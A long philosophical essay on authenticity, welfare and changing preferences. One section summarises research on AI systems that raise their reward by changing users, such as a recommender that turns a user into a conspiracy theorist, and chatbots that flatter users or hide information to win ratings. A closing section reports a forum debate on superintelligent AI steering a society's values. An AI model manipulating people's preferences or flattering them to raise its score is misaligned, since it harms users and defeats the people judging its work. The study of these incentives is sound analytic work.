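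These results undermine the use of authenticity as an independent test of whether a change is for the better. If observers call a desire authentic because they approve of it, they can't then cite its authenticity as a further reason to approve. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* readily accept that the kind Scrooge is the real one, although three ghosts frightened him into kindness in a single night. If the ghosts had used the same methods to turn a kind man into a miser, few readers would think the miser was the real man. The results do not prove that there is no true self, or that the true self is good. Pugh and colleagues note that people's way of identifying the true self may be wrong, and that a person's true self could be nasty.

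The theories of Christman and Mele are less exposed to this problem than the idea of a given self. People with different morals can agree on whether the dean bypassed Beth's judgement, because that is a question about what he did. But philosophers support these theories with judgements about cases, and the cases are not morally neutral. Mele's readers might be less sure that Beth's new values were foreign to her if the brainwashers had cured her of racism.

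Pugh and colleagues warn that the language of authenticity can serve as a cover for paternalism. A doctor who tells a patient with anorexia that her refusal to eat is not the real her may be right, but he might say the same about any choice he disliked. Families can do this too, and *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017) adds that patients can feel alienated when other people try to impose values on them. Christman's test offers some protection because it relies on the patient's own verdict on her desires, though someone still has to judge whether she is thinking clearly.

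### Changing Beth back

Authenticity can explain why Beth has a complaint even if she is happier than before. The dean replaced values that she had thought about for years, and no number of publications makes up for that. But authenticity cannot show that her new life is worse for her. If the dean had secretly given the unwilling addict a distaste for heroin, the distaste would also have been foreign at first, but the addict would be much better off and might well be grateful.

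Authenticity also doesn't settle what anyone should do about Beth now. If the dean repented and hired the brainwashers again to restore her old values, they would have to bypass her judgement a second time and destroy values she now endorses. It would be better for him to tell her what he did and pay for whatever help she needs to think it over. She may decide to keep the values the brainwashers gave her, and if she could have decided otherwise, they will be more her own than before she knew.

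## Measuring welfare when preferences change

The dean had no right to change Beth's values, but he may still have made her better off. Her life is going very well by her new preferences, since she gets what she wants, but it is a disaster by her old ones because it has no room for the other things she cared about. A preference theorist has to say which set of preferences determines whether she is better off.

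The problem also comes up in ordinary decisions. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who can either teach in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. He also describes an unmarried man who will regret his choice whether or not he marries. If he marries, he will adopt exacting ideas about marriage and wish he were single. If he stays single, he will relax those ideas and wish he were married. Neither person can find out which life is better by asking how they will feel afterwards.

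### The poet and the drug

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that when he was young, he wanted most of all to be a poet, but that now he is older and has no wish to write poems. Many desires are conditional on our still having them later. For example, someone who wants to go swimming tomorrow usually wants this only if she will still feel like it then. But in Parfit's example, the young man wanted to be a poet whether or not he would go on wanting it.

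Suppose a man wanted for years to write but no longer does. If every desire in a life counts towards how well the life goes, he has a reason to write anyway, because that would fulfil his old ambition. Most people would say he doesn't. But then they can't also claim that a sensible person gives equal weight to her past, present and future desires, which is how people often argue when they tell the young to save for old age.

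Parfit's other case is about a desire that does not exist yet. Someone offers to inject a woman with an addictive drug that will make her wake up every morning, for the rest of her life, with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if she does not satisfy it within an hour. She will always have plenty of the drug, and the injections are also neither pleasant nor painful. Otherwise her life will go on as before.

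Over fifty years, she would have more than 18,000 of these desires and satisfy every one. If her welfare were the sum of her satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the drug would be among the best things that ever happened to her. Hardly anyone would accept the offer, so it seems that satisfying a desire, even a strong one, does not always make a person better off. The case may resemble real addiction, which Robinson and Berridge think can make people want a drug more and more without liking it any better.

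One reply is that satisfying a desire only removes a lack, so creating a desire and then satisfying it makes the person no better off. This gives the right answer about the drug, but Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash was also a new desire, so it implies that hearing the songs did him no good, which seems strange.

In reply, Bykvist draws a finer distinction between favouring something and merely not wanting its opposite. Most people dislike headaches but feel neutral about not having one, so they could not improve their lives by acquiring a strong wish to be free of headaches and then satisfying it every day. The addict's desire may be similar if she sees nothing good in the injection and only feels driven to have it.

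Parfit thought it more plausible to count only global desires, which are about how a whole life, or a large part of it, should go. The woman can think about all 18,000 injections in advance and prefer to live without them. This explains why she should refuse, but only if her view of her life stays the same. A drug that also made her proud of her habit would change her global desires, and the preference theorist would again have to choose between her desires before and after the change.

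### Present desires, or each desire at its own time

The simplest proposal is to count only the desires a person has when she makes the decision. This deals with the lapsed poet, who no longer wants to write, and with the drug case, where the person doesn't yet want the injections. But it means that a student who doesn't care about her old age is no worse off for ruining it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that changes in what people value can be abrupt and short-lived. This makes the proposal look worse, because a preference that will be gone the next morning could determine which of two careers is better for someone over the next forty years.

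Suppose a woman can become a fiddler in Sweden or a philosopher in Oxford, and she would come to prefer whichever life she chose. Perhaps only the preferences she ends up with should count. Bykvist objects that the fiddler's life would then be best for her if she went to Sweden, and the philosopher's life would be best if she went to Oxford. She would have to know which life she was going to choose before she could work out which she should choose, so the view could not help her decide.

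Counting only fully informed preferences is not enough either. Suppose the bachelor learns that he would not enjoy being married. If he wanted to marry only if he would still want it afterwards, learning this will change his mind. But if he thinks marriage is sacred, he may still want to marry, just as an honest woman wants to be honest in future even if she stops caring about honesty. A married man with different ideals could be equally well informed and still disagree with him.

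Another proposal counts a desire toward a person's welfare only if she gets what she wants while she still wants it. Brandt discussed the difficulty of counting desires this way in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Suppose a boy of six decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a ride on a roller coaster. The proposal explains why his parents need not plan for the ride, and why he need not plan for it at forty-nine unless he still likes the idea.

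But Brandt also described a sceptic who rejected his religious upbringing and for most of his life wanted no priest called when he was dying. On his deathbed he weakens and asks for one. If a desire counts only while the person has it, the priest's visit is good for him, and his decades of wanting no priest count for nothing. If past desires also count, then so does the old desire for the roller coaster ride. Brandt could find no principled way to pick out the desires that matter, and he concluded that the idea of maximising the satisfaction of changing desires over a lifetime does not make clear sense. He thought it better to aim at happiness.

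The proposal also fails to deal with the drug, because the woman wants each injection at the moment she gets it.

### Judging each life from the inside

Bykvist is more optimistic than Brandt, but he simplifies the problem by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life and differ only between the lives she might lead. He also considers only her attitude to each life as a whole, which he represents with a number. The number is positive if she favours the life, negative if she disfavours it, and zero if she is neutral. Suppose the philosopher's choice between Sweden and Oxford has the following numbers, which Bykvist uses to show a contradiction.

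| | Her attitude to life as a fiddler | Her attitude to life in Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a fiddler | 0 | −2 |
| If she goes to Oxford | 8 | 6 |

It seems obvious that a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The Oxford life is then good for her (6) and the fiddler's life is not (0), so the fiddler's life can't be better for her. It also seems obvious that if she would prefer one life whichever she led, that life is better for her. She would prefer the fiddler's life by 0 to −2 while leading it, and by 8 to 6 while leading the Oxford life. Together, the two principles imply that the fiddler's life both is and is not better for her.

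Bykvist gives up the principle about what she would prefer either way. He argues that we should compare only the numbers on the diagonal of the table, 0 and 6, which show her attitude to each life when she is leading it. On his view, Oxford is better for her, and her attitude to a life she isn't leading is irrelevant. If she would love being a don once she was one, it doesn't matter that she would have hated the idea as a fiddler. He draws the same conclusion about rational choice in *Prudence for Changing Selves*.

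The principle he rejects also causes problems by itself. With three possible lives, it can imply that the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, even when her preferences within each life are consistent.

To use the diagonal, we have to be able to compare how much two possible versions of a person favour their lives. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. A more serious worry is that the method gives higher scores to people who are easy to please. In the table, the philosopher rates both lives eight points higher if she goes to Oxford. That may be because life at Oxford is good for her, or because something there, such as a mood-lifting drug in the college's drinks, has made her rate everything more highly. The diagonal would be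 the same in either case.

Bykvist assumes that her preferences are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so he could refuse to count attitudes that came from the port. But then we could not use his method to judge whether Beth is better off until we had decided whether her new values are her own. He also admits that he has not dealt with conflicts between a person's preferences at different times, or with the creation and satisfaction of new desires, which are the problems in Parfit's two cases.

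### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, takes up the conflict between different times. His question is how a person should choose, which is not quite the same as what is good for her, but he needs a standpoint too. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, and his current values might have favoured staying child-free while his values as a parent might have favoured adopting. He proposes that a person in this position should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and combine their values as one might combine the judgements of climate scientists about future sea levels. The value of an option X is a weighted sum:

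V(X) = a × past(X) + b × present(X) + c × future(X)

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and past(X) is how highly the person's past self rates option X. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to leave the city for her grandparents' farm. She used to hate the countryside and still doesn't care for it much, but she knows she would come to love the farm if she lived there. If she stays, she will gradually tire of the city.

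| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the farm | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Stay in the city | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The last column shows how her future self would rate each option if she chose it. With equal weights, moving scores 5 and staying scores about 6.7, so she should stay. If she gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.3 and her future self 0.6, moving scores 6.8 and staying scores 5.9, so she should move. Even if she ignores her past self, the answer depends on how she weights the other two, and she should move only if her present self gets less than four sevenths of the weight.

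The table doesn't determine which weights Nadia should use. According to Pettigrew's project description at the University of Bristol, the major work of the book is to examine how to assign them. To use a weighted sum, she must at least state how much she thinks her future self matters, whereas choosing a theory could leave that judgment implicit. But anyone who can influence that future self can also influence the result. If a company selling farms could make her enthusiastic enough to raise the 9 to 15, moving would score 7 with equal weights and would beat staying. To prevent this, she would have to give less weight to a self that the company had produced, which requires a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate.

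### A person whose scores can change

Engineers face a similar question when they train an AI system to maximise a score that stands for what its user wants, because the system may be able to raise the score by changing the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the question mathematically, starting from a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

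Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything in her that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. They write

R_θ(s, a, s′)

for the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to a step in which the system takes action a and the world goes from state s to state s′. The action can also change θ. So the same step can have several scores, and a person can score steps that she will live through only after she has changed.

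A policy is optimal for a given cognitive state θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all steps, with θ held fixed as the standard. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can, at each step, show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he gives 10 to each step in which he is left alone and −100 to each step in which he is shown conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown the theories. Over five steps, the totals are as follows.

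| Who gives the scores | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −500 | 500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

The two fixed standards disagree completely, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. If Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time, the first conspiracy scores −100, because his preferences have not yet changed, and the next four score 100 each. Over two steps, showing him conspiracies totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap keeps growing, so the system gains more by changing him the further ahead it plans.

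A weighted sum in Pettigrew's style does not settle the matter either, because the answer depends on the weights. Let p be the weight on Bob's original self and 1 − p the weight on the self he ends up with. Showing him conspiracies for five steps then scores 500 − 1,000p, and leaving him alone scores 50, so showing him conspiracies scores higher whenever p is below 0.45.

Weighting the scores of different selves makes sense only if each self reports honestly and on the same scale. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first step could arguably be far lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own scores to protect himself, and the two would go on outbidding each other forever. Nadia's case has the same problem, because nobody can check whether a self who does not exist yet is exaggerating.

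Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she hates being nudged, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people will side with the energised Diana. If both judgements are right, no rule based only on the numbers can give the correct answer in both cases.

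This is a strong argument against looking for a formula, though the numbers omit some features of the two cases. Bob's new preferences rest partly on false beliefs, which is a familiar reason to discount them, and Diana's reluctance may just be tiredness. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include beliefs and moods in θ because they doubt that existing methods can separate them from preferences. Separating them would help us assess Bob's and Diana's cases, but not that of the fiddler, who is neither misinformed nor tired in either life.

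### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system. They test the objectives on several examples, including Derek, a version of Parfit's poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would hate being a poet.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What the system does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
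|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Shows him conspiracies | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows him conspiracies | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
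| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not affect how she changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the person the designer trusts | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
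| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward judges each moment by the desires the person has at that moment. It has the same weakness, since it counts desires that the system has just created. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period come close to optimizing real-time reward. Final reward is worse because it judges every moment by the desires the person has at the end. Even if the system planned only one step ahead, it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward because people judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot may get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

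Initial reward gives the system no incentive to make later versions of the person easier to please, which makes it look safer. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the system will keep him one and draw him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The same objective changes Derek instead, because he can achieve his ambition only by becoming someone who hates it. The privileged reward can change him in the same way if the designer trusts his ambition. It also requires the designer to know which version of a person to trust, a question the other objectives were supposed to avoid.

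The natural shifts objective scores each step by the cognitive states the person would probably have been in if the system had done nothing, so it leaves room for her to grow up or change her mind. In effect, it is a weighted sum over her possible selves, with each weighted by how likely it was without the system. But the ambitious Derek is one of those selves, so the system pushes him into poetry. The objective also can't count it as a benefit when the system helps a person become wiser than she would have been on her own.

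Even a system that plans only one step ahead will change people when doing so raises its score immediately, although the gain usually comes later. In another example, clickbait scores well today but makes the user distrust all recommendations tomorrow, so a myopic system always serves it. A system that plans further ahead serves real news most of the time, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

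The two objectives that give good results for both Bob and Derek do so by forbidding nearly everything. Under constrained real-time reward, the system may not change how the person's cognitive state would have developed without it, which rules out good tutoring as well as conspiracy theories. ParetoUD (the UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") lets the system influence people only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that could not be better for any version without being worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. Diana's numbers are the same as his, so the system does nothing for her either and she stays on the couch.

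When ParetoUD does permit influence, the result can be odd. In one example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The best policy under ParetoUD is to make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this as hard to assess.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. A news feed has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing real news as doing nothing, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The natural course of a person's preferences is not necessarily good for her either, since it includes the effects of her friends, her job and advertising from other sources. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious or make difficult moral judgements about influence. They remain fairly hopeful,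 because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

Two later papers do not give a formula either. Keswani and colleagues, whose participants kept changing their minds about who should get the kidney, ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or none of these. They answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences develop, rather than treating them as a target, so that the changes are, among other things, coherent, well grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection. This may be a better requirement for designers, but it does not measure welfare. The Oxford don and the fiddler would each endorse how their preferences had developed, and we still would not know which was better off.

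### Dropping preferences

If welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, the standard for measuring it need not change when preferences do. A hedonist can compare how pleasant a person's life is before and after the change. She gives sensible answers to Parfit's cases, because the injections bring no pleasure and so no benefit, and the lapsed poet should write only if he or somebody else would enjoy it. She can also say that Bob is worse off if conspiracy theories keep him frightened and angry, even if he would never willingly give them up.

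On a hedonist's view, the dean did Beth a favour if Beth now enjoys her work as much as Ann does, and more than she enjoyed her old life. The hedonist would also say that Vera is better off liking her sealed room than longing for the park, whether or not the nurse asked first. A hedonist can still condemn the nurse for deceiving Vera, or point out that a mask and a walk would have been more pleasant, but can't say that Vera is missing anything merely because her contentment came from a drug. Nozick's experience machine raises the same difficulty.

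Hedonism may also depend on preferences. Pleasures feel very different from one another, and some philosophers think that all they have in common is that the person wants the experience while she is having it. On that view, hedonism amounts to counting only desires about experiences, each at the time the person has it.

An objective list theorist can disagree with a contented person about how well that person's life is going. If knowledge is on the list, Bob has lost something valuable, however much he enjoys his new opinions. Vera has lost fresh air, exercise and the company of anyone outside the room. Beth's case is harder to judge because she has gained achievements in philosophy and may have lost friendships. The theorist has to weigh these goods against each other, as Nadia had to weigh her selves. The theory may also imply that a woman who loves her life, and fully understands it, would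 be better off with a life she would hate.

Endorsement theories are a compromise, on which a life is good for someone if it contains worthwhile things and she approves of it. They explain why Vera's liking for the room is not enough, and why forcing a great career on someone who loathed it would not be good for them. But Bykvist points out that they still face the original problem when two lives are equally worthwhile and preference has to break the tie. If teaching philosophy and playing the fiddle are equally worthwhile, as they may well be, the philosopher's preferences decide which life is better for her, and she will prefer whichever one she chooses.

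## Consent beforehand, approval afterwards and approval step by step

A person's endorsement can't always show which of two lives is better for her, but it might still determine whether a change in her values is acceptable. If she agrees to the change beforehand, or is glad of it afterwards, other people seem to have little reason to object. But her view of the change may differ before, during and after it.

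### Agreeing to become a vampire

In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a woman with a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. Vampires are strong, fast and elegant, they drink the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they sleep in coffins. The woman's friends have all become vampires. They say they would never go back, but they can't explain to a human what is so good about it.

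Paul calls such an experience transformative because it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. Paul thinks having a first child is also transformative, as becoming a vampire would be.

People often make big decisions by picturing a future life and asking whether they want it. The woman can't do this because she can't picture a vampire's life from the inside. She can't rationally refuse the bite by this method either, since she doesn't know what she would be missing. Even if she could picture that life perfectly, she would still need to know whose assessment should count, the human's or the vampire's. Pettigrew would give each of them a weight, but Paul argues that the human doesn't know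 what the vampire's assessment is based on.

If Paul is right, nobody can give fully informed consent to a transformative change. But consent may not require knowing what the change will be like. A patient can validly agree to an operation without knowing how the recovery will feel, provided she understands the risks and what the operation is for. Paul suggests deciding instead by asking whether one wants to discover who one will become. The woman can answer that question in advance, but her answer may not justify the change. Wanting to discover who she would become would be a poor reason to start using heroin, for example.

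She could also rely on what other people tell her. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, Bloom (2019) says the main disagreement with Paul is over how far such reports should guide the choice, and compares becoming a vampire with becoming a parent and with eating durian, a pungent fruit. Reports about durian are useful because trying it barely changes people's other tastes. If most people who enjoy strong cheese also enjoy durian, a cheese lover has some reason to try it. The vampires' enthusiasm is weaker evidence because the bite changed the standards by which they judge. They would be more helpful on matters of fact, such as whether they still see their families.

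In *Transformative Choices*, Chang denies that cases like Paul's raise any difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. This is plausible if the only problem is ignorance, because Jeffrey's formula lets a person who doesn't know how good a life will be assign probabilities to the possibilities. But the vampire's bite in Paul's example also replaces u, her ratings of those possibilities. If she uses her present ratings, she has already decided that the human's assessment counts.

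### Learning to want something

In the vampire example, a person's values change all at once. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can also change gradually, by working towards values they don't yet fully grasp, which she calls aspiration. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear most of what is good about it, but she knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

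Her present tastes don't fully explain why she perseveres, because the symphonies still bore her, and she doesn't yet have a full understanding of the music to act on. Callard says she acts on a proleptic reason, which has two sides. One appeals to her as she is now, since she may like the quiet of a concert hall or want to keep up with a musical friend. She will fully grasp the other only if she becomes the person she is trying to be.

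Whether this requires a new kind of reason is debatable. The student might believe her friend that the music is worth appreciating, and want to appreciate what is worthwhile. Either way, she can rationally begin before she knows what she will find.

Aspiration also fits parenthood better than the bite does. In a review of Callard's *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that people who decide to have children imagine being parents, try to learn about it and spend time with other people's children. The decision comes in the middle of this longer process.

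This suggests that it is better to consent step by step than only once beforehand. The student can drop the class, or give up on Brahms and try Bach, so by continuing she renews her agreement as her understanding improves. A pill that made her love Brahms overnight would give her no chance to do this, even if she had asked for the pill.

Still, a person can aspire to the wrong thing. A boy who admires gangsters may work at becoming merciless and understand its appeal a little better every month. Aspiration also applies only to people who are trying to change, and the junior lawyer who stopped painting wasn't trying to become anyone in particular.

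### What a change can erase

Someone who has lived both before and after a change may seem to be the best judge of it. Unlike Mill's fool, the vampire appears to know both sides, because she has been human. On Paul's view, a person who has had an experience knows what it is like, and a vampire who returned to human life could make an informed decision about whether to be bitten again.

But the vampire may no longer remember very well what being human was like. People partly reconstruct their memories, filling the gaps with what they think now. In 1997 the psychologist Linda Levine reported a study of people who had supported Ross Perot when he dropped out of the 1992 American presidential race. Their later memories of how they had felt partly matched what they had since come to think of him. In such studies, people rarely remember a sad occasion as a happy one, but they misjudge how strongly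 they felt.

A person can also remember a feeling accurately and no longer see the sense in it. The lawyer may recall being thrilled by a certain green in her old paintings. She looks at it today and it is just green. If it really was beautiful, she has lost the ability to appreciate something, and her contentment at the firm is no evidence that the ability wasn't worth keeping. (A man who can't understand why he once enjoyed cruel practical jokes has lost nothing of the kind.)

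Having had an experience before also doesn't guarantee that someone knows what the next one will be like. *Familiar transformative experiences* (2023) argues that even a familiar kind of experience can transform someone, because her perspective and social surroundings now let her appreciate parts of it that she missed before. For example, a woman who moves back to her home town at fifty may find living there a new experience.

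### Being glad afterwards

Approval afterwards has one clear advantage, because the person knows how things turned out. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when people can use the approval they expect to feel later to decide what to do now. In one example, she is choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels cheerful.

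Her conclusion about the paper seems sound. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. She would love the child and be glad that she had not waited, yet she clearly ought to wait. Harman traces both arguments to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires:

A person should prefer now that something be true if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be at least as well placed to know the facts and evaluate them.

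A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal. If a woman knows that tomorrow she will have good grounds to believe it will rain, she might as well believe it today. A belief is meant to be true, and whether it will rain does not depend on when she considers it. Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The young mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she has no such reason.

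The girl would be glad either way, since if she waits she will love a different child. This shows that something is wrong with her argument, but overlooking it isn't her only mistake. People who expect to be glad either way usually conclude that both choices are reasonable, and in her case they aren't both reasonable. She also can't just pick the choice that would make her more glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would be passionately glad of the child if she had it and mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't, but not having the child would still be the better decision.

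Another of Harman's examples is closer to a change in values. A man who likes his own laziness and his habit of challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. He knows that the army would make him tough and respectful, and that he would come to value both qualities. He would be glad he had joined, but Harman denies that this is a good reason to join. His gladness would show that the army is good at making people approve of it.

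Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who decline a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing to deaf people, for their deaf baby. They will later love their child as he is, and reasonably not wish that he had grown up differently. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because it is worse to be deaf. Many deaf people reject this, and so does Howard (2015) in *Transforming Others*. Howard thinks that declining the implant may be the right decision, even though the parents' expectation that they will be glad of it is a bad argument for it. The case against Reflection for Desires does not depend on this dispute, because the fourteen-year-old is already a counterexample.

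Harman still regards later gladness as a reason to think that a choice is good, unless something defeats that reason. It is defeated if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from attachment to someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last condition is a serious limitation here, because a large enough change in values will often make a person unable to identify with who she would have been without it.

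### Treatments that produce their own approval

Suppose a drug warps a woman's perceptions so that she makes terrible choices and is delighted with both the choices and the drug. Harman says her gladness would be unreasonable, so it gives her no reason to take the drug. Vera's gladness is harder to dismiss this way, because she likes the sealed room and her drug gave her no false beliefs about it.

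The political philosopher John Rawls considered a psychiatrist who could use shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient would then conscientiously endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought her endorsement did nothing to justify the treatment. As Howard reconstructs the problem, the psychiatrist says that the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her.

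Howard thinks Rawls dismissed the patient's approval too quickly, because education also creates the approval people later give it. Parents make a child take piano lessons, and she later thanks them because the lessons taught her to love music. If Rawls's patient can defend her new belief with reasons of her own, her approval may also be more than a symptom of the treatment.

The difference matters if we treat approval as evidence. Suppose we are 60 per cent sure that a course of therapy is good for people. If it is good, 90 per cent of patients will approve of it afterwards, and if it is bad, 30 per cent will. (These numbers are only an illustration.) After one patient approves, the probability that the therapy is good rises to

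(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose that the treatment itself makes 95 per cent of patients approve, whether it is good or bad. Their approval is then no evidence either way, and the probability that the treatment is good stays at 0.6. Piano lessons are an intermediate case. They encourage a love of music, but many former pupils still resent them, so the gratitude of the others is some evidence that the lessons were good.

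Howard proposes comparing a person's attitudes in all the relevant futures, not only the one the decision would bring about. One of her examples is a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. But a boy with healthy legs would hardly grow up to reproach his father for leaving them alone. The clown's gratitude is therefore no reason to think he needed the injury.

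The same comparison shows why approval caused by a treatment doesn't count in its favour. Treated patients are glad they had the treatment, but untreated people are glad they escaped it, so neither group's approval shows that its own outcome is better. A more demanding test is whether someone would be glad to have had the treatment if she had it, and sorry to have missed it if she didn't. Harman leaves open whether even this test is reliable, but a treatment can't pass it just by making its patients grateful.

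### Approval at every step

If people can't foresee the results of a large change, and the change itself can make them approve of it, it may seem safer to make small changes and ask for approval each time. A person can understand fairly well what she is agreeing to when the change is small. But she may approve of each step even though she would have rejected the whole series at the start.

A toy model makes the difficulty exact. It is an illustration and does not describe how anyone's mind works. Let an arrow represent a set of values, with its direction recording how much the holder cares about various things relative to one another. The similarity between two sets of values is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and share nothing, and −1 if they are opposed. Every holder accepts a turn of 10 degrees, because a similarity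 of 0.985 looks like hardly any change. If every turn goes the same way, the similarity to the original values after n steps is

cos(10° × n).

| Steps taken | Similarity to the previous values | Similarity to the original values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.866 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.985 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.985 | −1 |

Each holder approved of the next step, but after nine steps the holder shares no values with the first, and after eighteen she wants the opposite of what the first wanted.

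The turns need not have a common direction. If each one is in a random direction, the average similarity to the starting direction after n steps is about 0.985 to the power n, which is 0.87 after nine steps and 0.22 after a hundred. An arrow turning at random on a flat page would often return close to its starting direction, but one that can turn in thousands of dimensions almost never will.

A proof can have nine hundred steps and still reach a true conclusion because each valid step preserves truth. But people can approve a change that loses a little of what they value, and over many changes these losses add up. Even if the person who held the original values would reject the final ones, that doesn't prove the final values are bad. A slave owner in 1750 might have rejected the whole series of changes that led to abolition, and he would have been wrong. The model includes only angles, not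 the reasons for each change, so it can't distinguish moral progress from value drift.

### Machines that serve the values they influence

In a 2026 online forum post, Roger Dearnaley argued that AI could lead a whole society through a series like this. He assumes that engineers build superintelligent machines that pursue whatever people want. The machines would also bring more persuasive media, brain implants, genetic engineering and drugs that turn desires up or down. People would use these to change themselves, and the machines would then serve the new wants and help with the next change. He compares this to fixing a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and telling the car to go wherever the vane points.

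Such a feedback loop might settle down, keep moving in one direction, swing back and forth or wander. Dearnaley guesses that it would wander through a space of roughly a billion dimensions until it got stuck. He thinks people's shared genes now pull cultures back when they stray, but genetic engineering could remove that restraint and make a fad permanent. For example, a society that decided everyone should adore blue cheese could pass the taste on to its children. He puts the risk of losing what we value in this way at roughly 50 per cent, but he offers no data or worked-out model, so the figure is best read as an indication of how worried he is.

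One critic in the forum replied that people wouldn't want to change their desires for its own sake, and would resist anything that changed them quickly. Dearnaley pointed to people who pay for Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite. The critic answered that these people are only trading some pleasure now for better health later, which seems right. Dearnaley's other example is more convincing. Many Christians want to become better Christians, which includes coming to want different things.

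The critic also objected that a superintelligent machine that shared our values would see the danger as clearly as Dearnaley does and would not let the future become worthless. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, prevent people from building more machines like itself, and switch itself off. Another participant added that such a machine would know how poorly people understand their own wants, so it would not simply do whatever they said they wanted at the time.

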